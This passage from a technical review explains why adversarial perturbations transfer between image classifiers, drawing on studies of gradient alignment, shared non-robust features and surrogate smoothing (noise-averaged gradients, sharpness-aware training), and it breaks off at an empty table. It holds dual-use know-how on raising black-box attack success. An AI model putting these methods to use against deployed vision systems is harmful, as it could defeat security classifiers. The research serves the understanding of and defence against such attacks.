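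$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right\}$$

The squared cosines between $g$ and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so $k\alpha^2$ cannot exceed 1. The limit is attainable because one can rotate the axes until $g$ makes the same angle with $k$ of them. For $\alpha = 0.02$, the lemma allows 2,500 directions, so in principle 2,500 surrogates could have mutually orthogonal gradients that each have an alignment of 0.02 with the target's.

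### Slices through the decision boundaries

A perturbation this long may end far outside the region where the linear formula holds. To see how the networks behave at such distances, Liu and colleagues mapped each network's predictions over a plane in input space that contains a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient, and the other a random direction at right angles to it.

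Each of the five networks classified the image correctly only in a limited region around the photograph, and the boundaries of these regions nearly coincided. The regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a shorter step along the gradient was enough to make the other networks misclassify the image.

The regions were also narrow in the opposite direction, in which VGG-16's loss should fall. Gradient alignment can't explain this, because under the linear formula, reversing a harmful perturbation makes it helpful. Liu and colleagues attribute it to curvature: far enough from the photograph, moving along the original line no longer makes the correct class more probable. All five networks seem sensitive to movement along this line in either direction. This shared sensitivity could account for some of the transfer that the cosines don't explain.

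VGG-16's correct region also contained a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked. A small perturbation that ends in such a hole misleads only VGG-16. However, these observations come from one photograph and two directions out of about 150,000. Liu and colleagues also didn't quantify how closely the outlines matched.

The networks' predictions agreed much less outside the correct region. Each network produced only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels over the whole plane, so the plane contained no targeted example for nearly 98% of labels. This helps explain why one-step targeted attacks produced the chosen label for only about 1% of images, even on the surrogate.

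An iterated attack could produce the chosen label for every image on the surrogate, but the other networks gave that label to at most 4% of the altered images. Raising the root-mean-square change from 23 to 31 barely helped. The networks also disagreed under untargeted attacks. When a one-step perturbation from VGG-16 made two networks misclassify an image, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. That is far above chance, with 999 wrong labels available, but well below the 84.6% agreement between Goodfellow and colleagues' linear and maxout classifiers on MNIST.

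An untargeted perturbation only has to leave the region of the correct label, and the outline of that region is largely the same across models. A targeted perturbation has to reach the region of a particular wrong label, whose location varies more between models. Liu and colleagues got target labels to transfer much more often by attacking several networks at once.

### How many directions two models share

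Tramèr and colleagues used their lemma to count the directions in which an image is vulnerable. They built $k$ orthogonal perturbations, each with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the surrogate's gradient, and checked which ones changed the surrogate's answer. A larger $k$ gives more directions to try, but each is less aligned with the gradient. They tried several values of $k$, kept the set with the most successes, and tested those perturbations on the target.

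They did this for two pairs of MNIST networks, limiting perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 5. That limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 per pixel, three times that of Szegedy and colleagues' minimal perturbations. The counts are averages per image.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that misled the surrogate | 44.28 | 15.18 |
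| Those that also misled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Success of random mixtures on the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Success of random mixtures on the target | 89% | 63% |

The random mixtures are perturbations of the same length drawn from the space the directions span. Their success shows that the directions span a continuous region of adversarial inputs, rather than the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues first imagined. When an image has 44 successful directions, none of them can have had a cosine above about 0.15 with the gradient, so a perturbation can succeed even when it points far from the gradient's direction.

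Tramèr and colleagues describe the shared space as having about 25 dimensions, a figure that comes from the fully connected pair. The convolutional pair shared only about two of the directions. The count also depends on the budget $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, about $(\varepsilon \|g\|/\gamma)^2$ orthogonal directions raise the loss by a fixed amount $\gamma$, so doubling the budget should roughly quadruple the count, as long as the linear approximation holds.

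Tramèr and colleagues found a similar result when they attacked malware detectors that describe each Android program by 1,000 yes-or-no features. Each perturbation could change at most ten features. They found an average of 42 perturbations per program with no altered features in common, and 22 of these transferred.

### The gap between two boundaries

The same paper also measured how far apart two models' boundaries lie. Starting from a test digit, the team moved in a fixed direction until each model changed its answer, then took the difference between the two distances as the gap between the boundaries. They used three kinds of direction: towards an adversarial example, the nearest digit of another class, or a random input that the surrogate assigned to another class.

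Tramèr and colleagues compared a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network trained on MNIST. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the boundary. The boundaries were close together even in random directions, so their similarity isn't confined to the directions that attacks exploit. The main exception was when the support vector machine served as the surrogate, which made the gaps in adversarial directions much larger. The researchers suspect that this came from how their implementation handles multiple classes.

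For two neural networks, the distance to the surrogate's boundary in the adversarial direction averaged 1.64, and the gap between the two models' boundaries averaged 0.32. On average, a perturbation that just crosses the surrogate's boundary would therefore need to be about a fifth longer to cross the target's as well. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that minimal perturbations transfer much better when lengthened.

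When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, but the total distance of 2.27 was still well within the budget of 5. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this defence left the boundary in roughly the same place and mainly damaged the gradient information that a white-box attacker would use. If so, a surrogate with intact gradients could be a better guide to the defended model's boundary than that model's own gradient.

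### Accurate models that share no weakness

Despite these similarities, two accurate models don't have to share adversarial examples, even if neither is robust. Tramèr and colleagues found conditions that roughly guarantee that such models share them, but also built a case where they don't.

They began with a perturbation that requires no model at all. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, let $\delta$ be half the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. The attack moves each input towards the opposite class:

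$$r = -\varepsilon \, y \, \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

With a budget of 4, this perturbation had the following effect on four models trained to tell 3s from 7s.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

To explain this, Tramèr and colleagues treat each model as a linear classifier applied to features $\phi(x)$, which may be the raw pixels, their products or the activations of a network's last hidden layer. Their theorem guarantees that the perturbation has a non-zero chance of fooling the model, but nothing stronger, if two conditions hold. The classifier's weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, and shifting the input must shift the features along that same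 difference. The convolutional network didn't meet the second condition, yet it got 24% of the shifted digits wrong.

In the counterexample, two centre pixels in every image were altered, and pixel values could be negative. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel reveals the class by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and identify the class from the sign of the product.

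Before this change, adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, ordinary gradient attacks misled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels misled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. An attacker could fool both models only by combining the two perturbations. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data behave this way.

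*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) claims that perturbations from more complex models are more likely to transfer to other classifiers, and reports support from deep networks. The counterexample also limits this claim, because the quadratic model is more complex than the linear one, yet its perturbation had no effect on the linear model.

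### Architecture and initial weights

Liu and colleagues' five networks were all convolutional. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, hybrids and transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image. All had an accuracy between 79% and 83%. The team measured the similarity of two models by how well attacks transfer between them:

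$$\mathrm{SAT}(A, B) = \ln\left(100 \times \frac{t_{A \to B} + t_{B \to A}}{2}\right)$$

Here $t_{A \to B}$ is the transfer rate from $A$ to $B$ among images that both models classify correctly. The full definition adds a small floor so that the logarithm is defined when the transfer rate is zero. The attacks took 50 steps and changed each pixel by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Hwang and colleagues also trained repeated versions of two architectures: ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Undoing the logarithm in their average scores gives these typical transfer rates:

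| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimisation settings, such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or type of supervision | 26% | 31% |

The figure for all 69 architectures is about 15%, far below the 75% or more in Liu and colleagues' tests, but their perturbations were about three times as large.

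To find out which design choices mattered, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components and fitted a regression model that predicts two networks' similarity from the differences between their components. They then shuffled the values of one component at a time to see how much the predictions depended on it. The basic architecture type mattered most, followed by the stem, the layer that first processes the image. Whether a network used depthwise convolutions, which need less computation than standard ones, made little difference.

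Sorting the networks into ten clusters also showed the stem's influence. Although ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, it fell into the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T. Networks in that cluster typically have a stem that cuts the image into 4-by-4 patches.

The analysis can't fully separate architecture from training. The 69 networks were pretrained models from a public library, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge some differences in how they were trained, which alone reduce transfer considerably. The score also averages both directions, so it misses the asymmetries described earlier. It does seem to reflect something beyond attacks, because averaging two networks' outputs reduced errors on ordinary images less when their similarity score was high, with a modest correlation of −0.32 over 2,346 pairs.

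### Does the boundary's position explain transfer?

All of these measurements are averages. Katzir and Elovici's *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* considers single examples and argues that whether one transfers depends only on the two models' decision boundaries. This is close to restating what transfer means. It applies equally to two networks that share most of their adversarial examples and to Tramèr and colleagues' linear and quadratic models, which share almost none, so it can't explain why transfer is common in the first case and nearly absent in the second.

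Katzir and Elovici's experiments are more informative, because they measure how much the boundary moves when only the initial weights change. They trained 101 convolutional networks with the same design on the same MNIST data, and used one as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. They then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 digits, using a method that ends very close to the surrogate's boundary. On average, an example misled just 8% of the targets. In a similar experiment with VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average was 36%.

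Katzir and Elovici then made matching examples on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. The two surrogates gave the same transfer result 80% of the time, but excluding the examples that misled no target lowered this to 27%. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't practically predict whether a given example will transfer without knowing the target's parameters. So they consider transfer a poor tool for anyone who can't risk a failed attempt, such as a traveller trying to get past an airport's face recognition system.

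Much of this unpredictability probably comes from the attack they chose. An example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary can fail to cross the target's if that boundary is slightly farther away. Hwang and colleagues' attacks continued past the surrogate's boundary, and about two thirds of their adversarial images transferred between networks that differed only in their initial weights, though their study used different data.

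Katzir and Elovici's results also show that perturbations transfer much more often for some images than for others. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.02 among examples made from the same digit and 0.18 among all examples. An attacker who knows the target's design could train several networks and pick the images whose perturbations transfer between them. This should make transfer to the target more likely, though it wouldn't provide the certainty that Katzir and Elovici have in mind.

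Their last experiment tested the MNIST examples on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The examples misled the forests 74% of the time, against 8% for the convolutional networks, even though the surrogate was a convolutional network. Demontis and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in their own forests and looked inside the trees for the cause. One tree classified a digit by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Decision trees take their thresholds from values in the training data, so if a pixel is almost always black in one class, its threshold can be just above zero, and a tiny change can cross it.

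## Experiments on the training data: do models share features?

The linear and quadratic models that Tramèr and colleagues trained on altered digits had separate weaknesses because they had learned different patterns. By contrast, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks trained separately in the ordinary way usually learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns misleads all of them. To test this, the researchers changed the training data and checked what a new network learned from it.

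### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

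$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \, f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

For a useful non-robust feature, the second average is negative, so an attacker can reverse the correlation. In photographs of cats and dogs, the shape of the ears might be a robust feature and a faint texture in the fur a non-robust one. Ordinary training uses whatever predicts the class, robust or not. If the texture really differs between cats and dogs, a second network trained on other photographs will probably learn it too.

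Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls this definition vacuous. For any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that matches it on all the real data and differs only on other inputs, so every dataset has non-robust features under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal framework doesn't quite capture the intuitive idea, so the case for shared features depends on the experiments.

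### Training on wrong labels

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.
2. Pick a class $t$ for each training image, and perturb the image until the network classifies it as $t$. The Euclidean budget is 0.5, a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.
3. Label the perturbed image $t$. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
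4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose $t$ at random in one version of the experiment. In the other, they used the next class in a fixed order, so all images of one class got the same wrong label. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and insects. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

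| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is especially surprising because the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would answer "next class" on the test images too. The new network did so for only 16.2% of them and gave the correct class for 43.7%. It must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in ordinary images of class $t$.

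When Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the result reversed. The new network predicted the correct class for 5.8% of the test images and the next class for 65.5%. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's prediction, so these added little that the new network could learn about class $t$.

The random-label accuracy probably overstates the role of non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain why, using the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attack can change by only 0.1. With random labels, the feature's correlation with the assigned label starts at zero, and the attack raises it to 0.1. A network could learn from this weak correlation even though the feature is robust. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that robust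 features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label version.

This leak can't explain the next-class result. If every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", the feature's correlation with the label starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so a model that relies on the feature still learns the wrong answer. The next-class result of 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

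A companion experiment removed the fragile patterns instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original. A network trained normally on the resulting images had 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 48.2% under attack with a budget of 0.25. A network trained on the original images had 4.5% accuracy under the same attack. When an ordinary network guided the reconstruction, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. The training method was the same for all three sets of images, so at least some of the vulnerability must come from the data.

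If the data contain such features, they should also appear in images unlike everyday photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes this claim in its title. The paper uses saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a prediction, to illustrate how robust and ordinary classifiers trained on medical images of organs differ. Under attack, a robust classifier's map stays stable and makes some anatomical sense, while an ordinary classifier's map changes easily.

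### The link with transfer

To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled ordinary networks of each architecture. The adversarial examples more often misled the architectures that learned more from the relabelled images. The same pattern held for targeted attacks.

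This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only five architectures and one surrogate. An architecture that is unusually sensitive to faint patterns might both learn well from perturbed images and be easy to mislead, whichever surrogate made the perturbations. Repeating the comparison with several surrogates would help distinguish this general sensitivity from features shared specifically with the ResNet-50.

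Eric Wallace, another commenter on the paper, suggested that the new network might simply be a copy of the old one, learned through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures. They say that copying the old network's features would match what they had proposed, and that those features must be useful on real data, because otherwise the new network would do badly on unaltered images.

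### Perturbations that mislead only one network

Nakkiran showed that an attack can succeed without using shared features. He trained a ResNet-18 called $f$ on CIFAR-10, along with ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, that started from different random weights. His attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that $f$ assigns to the target class $t$ and the other ten still assign to the correct class $y$. It does this by minimising

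$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

He then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and repeated the next-class relabelling experiment. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the network predicts the target class. The last two columns are for a network trained on the relabelled images and tested on unaltered ones.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on a new network | Correct answers after relabelling | Next-class answers after relabelling |
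|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The attack was designed not to fool the ten extra networks, but it also failed to fool a network that wasn't used to create the perturbations. A network trained on these perturbations learned nothing useful about the target class and mostly learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

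However, besides removing features of the target class, the extra term in the loss may add non-robust features of the correct class, because it rewards changes that make the ten networks more confident in that class. A network trained on the resulting data would then be more likely to link the original class with the wrong label, which could explain some of the rise in next-class answers from 40.4% to 75.9%. The perturbations may therefore contain more features than the results suggest, even though they contain nothing useful about the target class.

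The ordinary attacks in the table also complicate the original result, because with the maximum norm the new network gave more next-class answers than correct ones, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Nakkiran used a Euclidean budget of 2.5, five times theirs, a different architecture, and 10 attack steps instead of 100. How much a network relies on non-robust features rather than visible ones evidently depends on such settings.

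Nakkiran also gave an example in which the fragility comes from overfitting. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Pixel changes of 0.01 were then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

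Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that many, not all, adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs in models therefore won't eliminate them. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful. When they added his attack to their plot of transfer against learning for the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

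The two papers are therefore compatible. The relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks alter patterns that help to classify real images, and Nakkiran's construction shows that a network can be vulnerable in ways that such patterns don't explain. The comparison between his two kinds of attack is more informative about transfer than either result alone, because both mislead the surrogate about equally often but only the ordinary attack misleads other networks. But all his networks were ResNet-18s trained on the same data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the transfer between different architectures comes from shared features.

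*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on this distinction by using the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial inputs that don't directly exploit non-robust features. It argues that the theory of Ilyas and colleagues leaves these inputs out. If attacks produce both kinds of input, the average transfer rate depends partly on the proportion of each.

### The same mistake or a different one

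If two networks respond to the same feature of a wrong class, a perturbation that adds this feature should make both give the same wrong answer. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, checked how often this happens. They took images that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly, kept the perturbations that misled the surrogate, and recorded whether the target predicted the correct class, the same wrong class as the surrogate, or a different wrong class.

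On three datasets with ten classes each, when the target made an error, it usually picked the same wrong class as the surrogate, out of nine possible wrong classes. Pairs of networks with higher transfer rates also made more of the same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99. This correlation is weaker evidence than the matching errors, because the same mistakes make up most of the transfer rate and so the two are bound to rise together.

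With only ten classes, two models can easily make the same mistake by chance, so the team also tested aircraft photographs with 100 classes. According to the supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), untargeted attacks still caused both models to make the same mistake at a high rate. In targeted attacks from a ResNet-18 on a VGG-16, only 6% to 10% of the VGG-16's errors matched the ResNet-18's, compared with about 1% expected by chance. When the two networks made different mistakes after a one-step untargeted attack, they tended to choose aircraft from the same manufacturer. Some of the differing wrong labels that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet may also have been for similar classes.

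Very similar networks also made different mistakes. On STL-10, another set of photographs, a one-step targeted attack caused two networks to make different mistakes about 20% of the time, even when they had the same architecture and initial weights. A larger perturbation budget made the networks share the same mistake more often but did not reduce how often their mistakes differed.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that one perturbation can contain features of several classes, and that networks weight these features differently. To test this, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 image so that one network classified it as a random class $t_1$ and another as a random class $t_2$. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, using either $t_1$ or $t_2$ as the label throughout. The table gives these networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

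| Networks under attack | Label used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's class | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's class | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | First network's class | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Second network's class | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | First network's class | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Two VGG-16s | Second network's class | 11.0% | 73.1% |

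In most cases the new networks learned something useful from both labels, so the same image contained features of two wrong classes. Waseda and colleagues count every result as above chance, but two of them, 10.2% and 11.0%, are barely above it. Both come from a ResNet-18 trained on labels aimed at a VGG-16. A ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with labels aimed at another VGG-16, so the architecture generally seems able to learn these features, and the two failures may come from the training process.

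The supplement also works through a simple case in which each input has 1,000 weak features. Each feature averages +0.11 for one class and −0.11 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Model A is linear, with weights that rise steadily from 1 on the first feature to 1,000 on the last, and model B has the same weights in reverse order. Both are more than 99% accurate. If an attacker shifts the first 500 features by 0.22 towards the wrong class, A classifies over 90% of inputs correctly, while B classifies fewer than 10% correctly.

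The perturbation misleads only one of these models, even though their gradient alignment is 0.5, far higher than Liu and colleagues measured between ImageNet networks. A sign attack with the same maximum-norm limit would shift all 1,000 features and mislead both. Sharing features therefore makes transfer possible, but whether a particular perturbation transfers also depends on how each model weights the features that the perturbation changes.

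Allowing models to put different weights on shared features makes the shared-features account more realistic but harder to refute. The account can then explain the same mistakes by the shared features and different mistakes by the different weights, so almost any pattern of errors would fit it unless someone measures the weights independently. Waseda and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features cause every mistake of either kind.

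One prediction tested was that a perturbation that must mislead two networks should rely more on features that many networks use. Adding a DenseNet-121 to a targeted attack on a ResNet-18 raised the number of matching mistakes on a VGG-16 from 426 to 842 out of 5,000 images, while the number of different mistakes fell slightly, from 250 to 216. These counts understate the gain, because the combined attack misled the ResNet-18 itself on only 3,012 images, down from 4,586.

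### Different data, tasks and training goals

The feature account predicts transfer between networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data, since the samples share the useful patterns. Szegedy and colleagues found such transfer when they split MNIST, as did Papernot and colleagues with five disjoint training sets. Transfer should fail if the models can't use the same patterns. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models trained on independent subsets of the input features, as if one were trained only on the left half of each image and the other only on the right. A perturbation computed on one model would not affect the other, but a perturbation computed on a model trained on whole images should still cause both to misclassify.

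A perturbation made for one model can make another model's answer wrong by its own labels even if the two have no classes in common, although they can't then make the same mistake. The linear formula doesn't require shared classes, because it compares only the two models' input gradients. Wiyatno and colleagues' survey includes transfer between tasks, such as between semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, and object detection. Waseda and colleagues cite an attack by Naseer and colleagues that transferred between models trained on different kinds of image, such as cartoons and paintings. Features like edges and textures could be useful in all these tasks, but successful transfer doesn't show which features were responsible.

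If models for different tasks share useful features, adversarial transfer should correlate with success in transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task becomes the starting point for another. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, argue from theory that each kind of transfer indicates the other. They propose two measures of adversarial transfer and report that these correlate positively with transfer learning on a range of datasets. Adversarial transfer could therefore help predict which existing network will adapt well to a new task. The correlation is weaker evidence about non-robust features in particular, because transfer learning can also benefit from robust ones.

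*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that non-robust features are useful to any model trained on the same data. It compares supervised classifiers with networks trained by other methods, including contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, and masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in missing parts. The paper finds that non-robust features useful to networks trained by one method are not useful to those trained by another, and that adversarial examples hardly transfer between methods.

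Some of that failure may come from the attacks, because each one raises the loss for its own training approach. A perturbation that makes a network worse at filling in missing pixels doesn't necessarily push the image towards another class. But Hwang and colleagues, who tested only classifiers, also found much less transfer between networks with different training regimes than between networks with different initial weights. Such results don't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who don't claim that every model will learn the fragile features in a dataset. A network's training goal influences which of the features available in the data it learns.

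## Changing the smoothness of the surrogate

Comparing a VGG surrogate with a DenseNet one changes the architecture, the accuracy and the loss surface at once. In a more controlled experiment, researchers keep the target fixed and try to change only how sharply the surrogate's loss surface curves. Under the linear formula, any change in transfer must then come from gradient alignment. Some experiments smooth the gradients of a trained network, and others change how the network is trained.

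### Averaging gradients over noise

To test their suspicion about rough loss surfaces, Wu and Zhu replaced the surrogate's gradient $\hat{g}(x)$ with its average over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{G}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\hat{g}(x + \sigma\xi)\right] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat{g}(x + \sigma\xi_i)$$

Each $\xi_i$ is an independent sample of Gaussian noise with variance 1, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and $m$ is the number of samples. The exact average over the noise is the gradient of a smoothed loss surface, where the loss at each point is the mean loss over noisy copies of that point. This smoothing largely removes bumps much narrower than the noise but keeps broad slopes.

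Wu and Zhu measured the cosine between this averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient, with $\sigma = 15$ on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. For a VGG target, the cosine rose steadily with the number of samples, whether the surrogate was another VGG or a DenseNet.

To see why, suppose each sampled gradient is the sum of a part that all the samples share and a random part five times as long. If the random parts are independent, averaging $m$ samples shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. The cosine between the average and the shared part is then $1/\sqrt{1 + 25/m}$, which is 0.20 for one sample, 0.67 for 20 and 0.89 for 100. Most of the gain comes from the first 20 samples, which is consistent with Wu and Zhu's attacks, where the benefit began to level off at about 30. Averaging can't remove a quirk of the surrogate that extends over the whole neighbourhood, so the alignment with the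 target stays limited however many samples the attacker takes.

To see what the averaging discards, Wu and Zhu split the surrogate's gradient into two perpendicular parts:

$$\hat{g} = a\,\hat{G} + h, \qquad h \cdot \hat{G} = 0$$

Wu and Zhu used a ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a DenseNet-121 as the target. A small step along either $\hat{G}$ or $h$ changed the ResNet's prediction. The DenseNet was still fairly sensitive to $\hat{G}$ but hardly responded to $h$. The ordinary gradient therefore uses some of the perturbation budget on a direction that has little effect on the target. Each published map shows only one plane through input space, but Wu and Zhu report consistent results for other pairs of models.

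The next table gives the percentage of perturbed ImageNet images that each target misclassified, with a perturbation budget of 15. Both attacks used 100 gradient computations per image. The ordinary attack took 100 small steps, and the smoothed attack took five larger steps with 20 noise samples per step.

| Surrogate | Target | Ordinary gradients | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| densenet121 | resnet152 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
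| densenet121 | vgg13_bn | 62.2 | 82.2 |
| resnet152 | vgg19_bn | 42.9 | 72.6 |
| vgg13_bn | densenet121 | 24.1 | 49.2 |
| vgg13_bn | vgg19_bn | 90.6 | 96.4 |

The difference in step count doesn't explain the gains. In the earlier comparison of six classifiers, five ordinary steps of the same size did worse than the 100 small steps here, in both directions between densenet121 and vgg13_bn. Smoothing also leaves much of the asymmetry between these two networks, at 82.2% against 49.2%. If rough gradients were the only reason VGG networks were poor surrogates in these tests, smoothing should have narrowed the gap more.

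The noise must be strong enough to smooth out the bumps in the surface, but not so strong that it averages over images whose gradients carry little information about the original. Wu and Zhu got the best results with $\sigma$ at about 15.

The smoothed attack's success can also be explained without gradients. The attack looks for a perturbation that still works after noise is added to the image, and such a perturbation probably lies well inside a region of wrong answers. The region's boundaries shift from one model to another, so a perturbation far from them is more likely to transfer. Consistent with this, the attack's images also withstood rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than ordinary adversarial images, although they were optimized only against noise.

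Momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient into the next, is another kind of averaging. Attacks from densenet121 on resnet18 fooled the target 72.7% of the time with momentum alone, 84.5% with noise averaging alone, and 91.1% with both. Averaging along the attack path evidently removes some variation that remains after averaging around each point.

### Early stopping and flat regions of weight space

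A network is flat in weight space if small changes to its weights barely raise its training loss. This property is separate from smoothness in input space. An attack changes only the image, so it isn't obvious that flatness in weight space should affect it.

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, in *Going Further*, found that how long a surrogate is trained seems to affect how well its attacks transfer. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training data), saved it after every epoch, and used each saved copy to attack nine fully trained networks with a perturbation budget of 4. The average success rate peaked at 70.5% after epoch 53 and fell to 56.7% by epoch 150.

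The success rate peaked just after a cut in the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. The standard schedule divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. When Gubri and colleagues instead made a single cut at epoch 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it. With no cut, the success rate levelled off without peaking. The peak therefore depends on the learning rate, not just the number of epochs.

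Sharpness in weight space, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, dropped abruptly after each cut in the learning rate and then slowly rose. Gubri and colleagues picture training as a ball bouncing between the sides of a valley. A lower learning rate lets the ball descend to the valley floor, and it eventually falls into a narrow hole there. On their account, a network in such a hole has learned a representation too specific to produce good surrogate gradients.

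To test this more directly, they trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(w + v)$$

Each training step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. With the usual $\rho$ of 0.05, average success on the nine targets rose to 79.7%, 9 points above the best early-stopped copy.

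Gubri and colleagues then raised $\rho$ to 0.4, twice the largest value people usually consider, and named the method RFN. The table shows results from a separate set of tests, averaged over their nine CIFAR-10 targets and ten ImageNet targets. It includes slight adversarial training, the subject of the next subsection, for comparison.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
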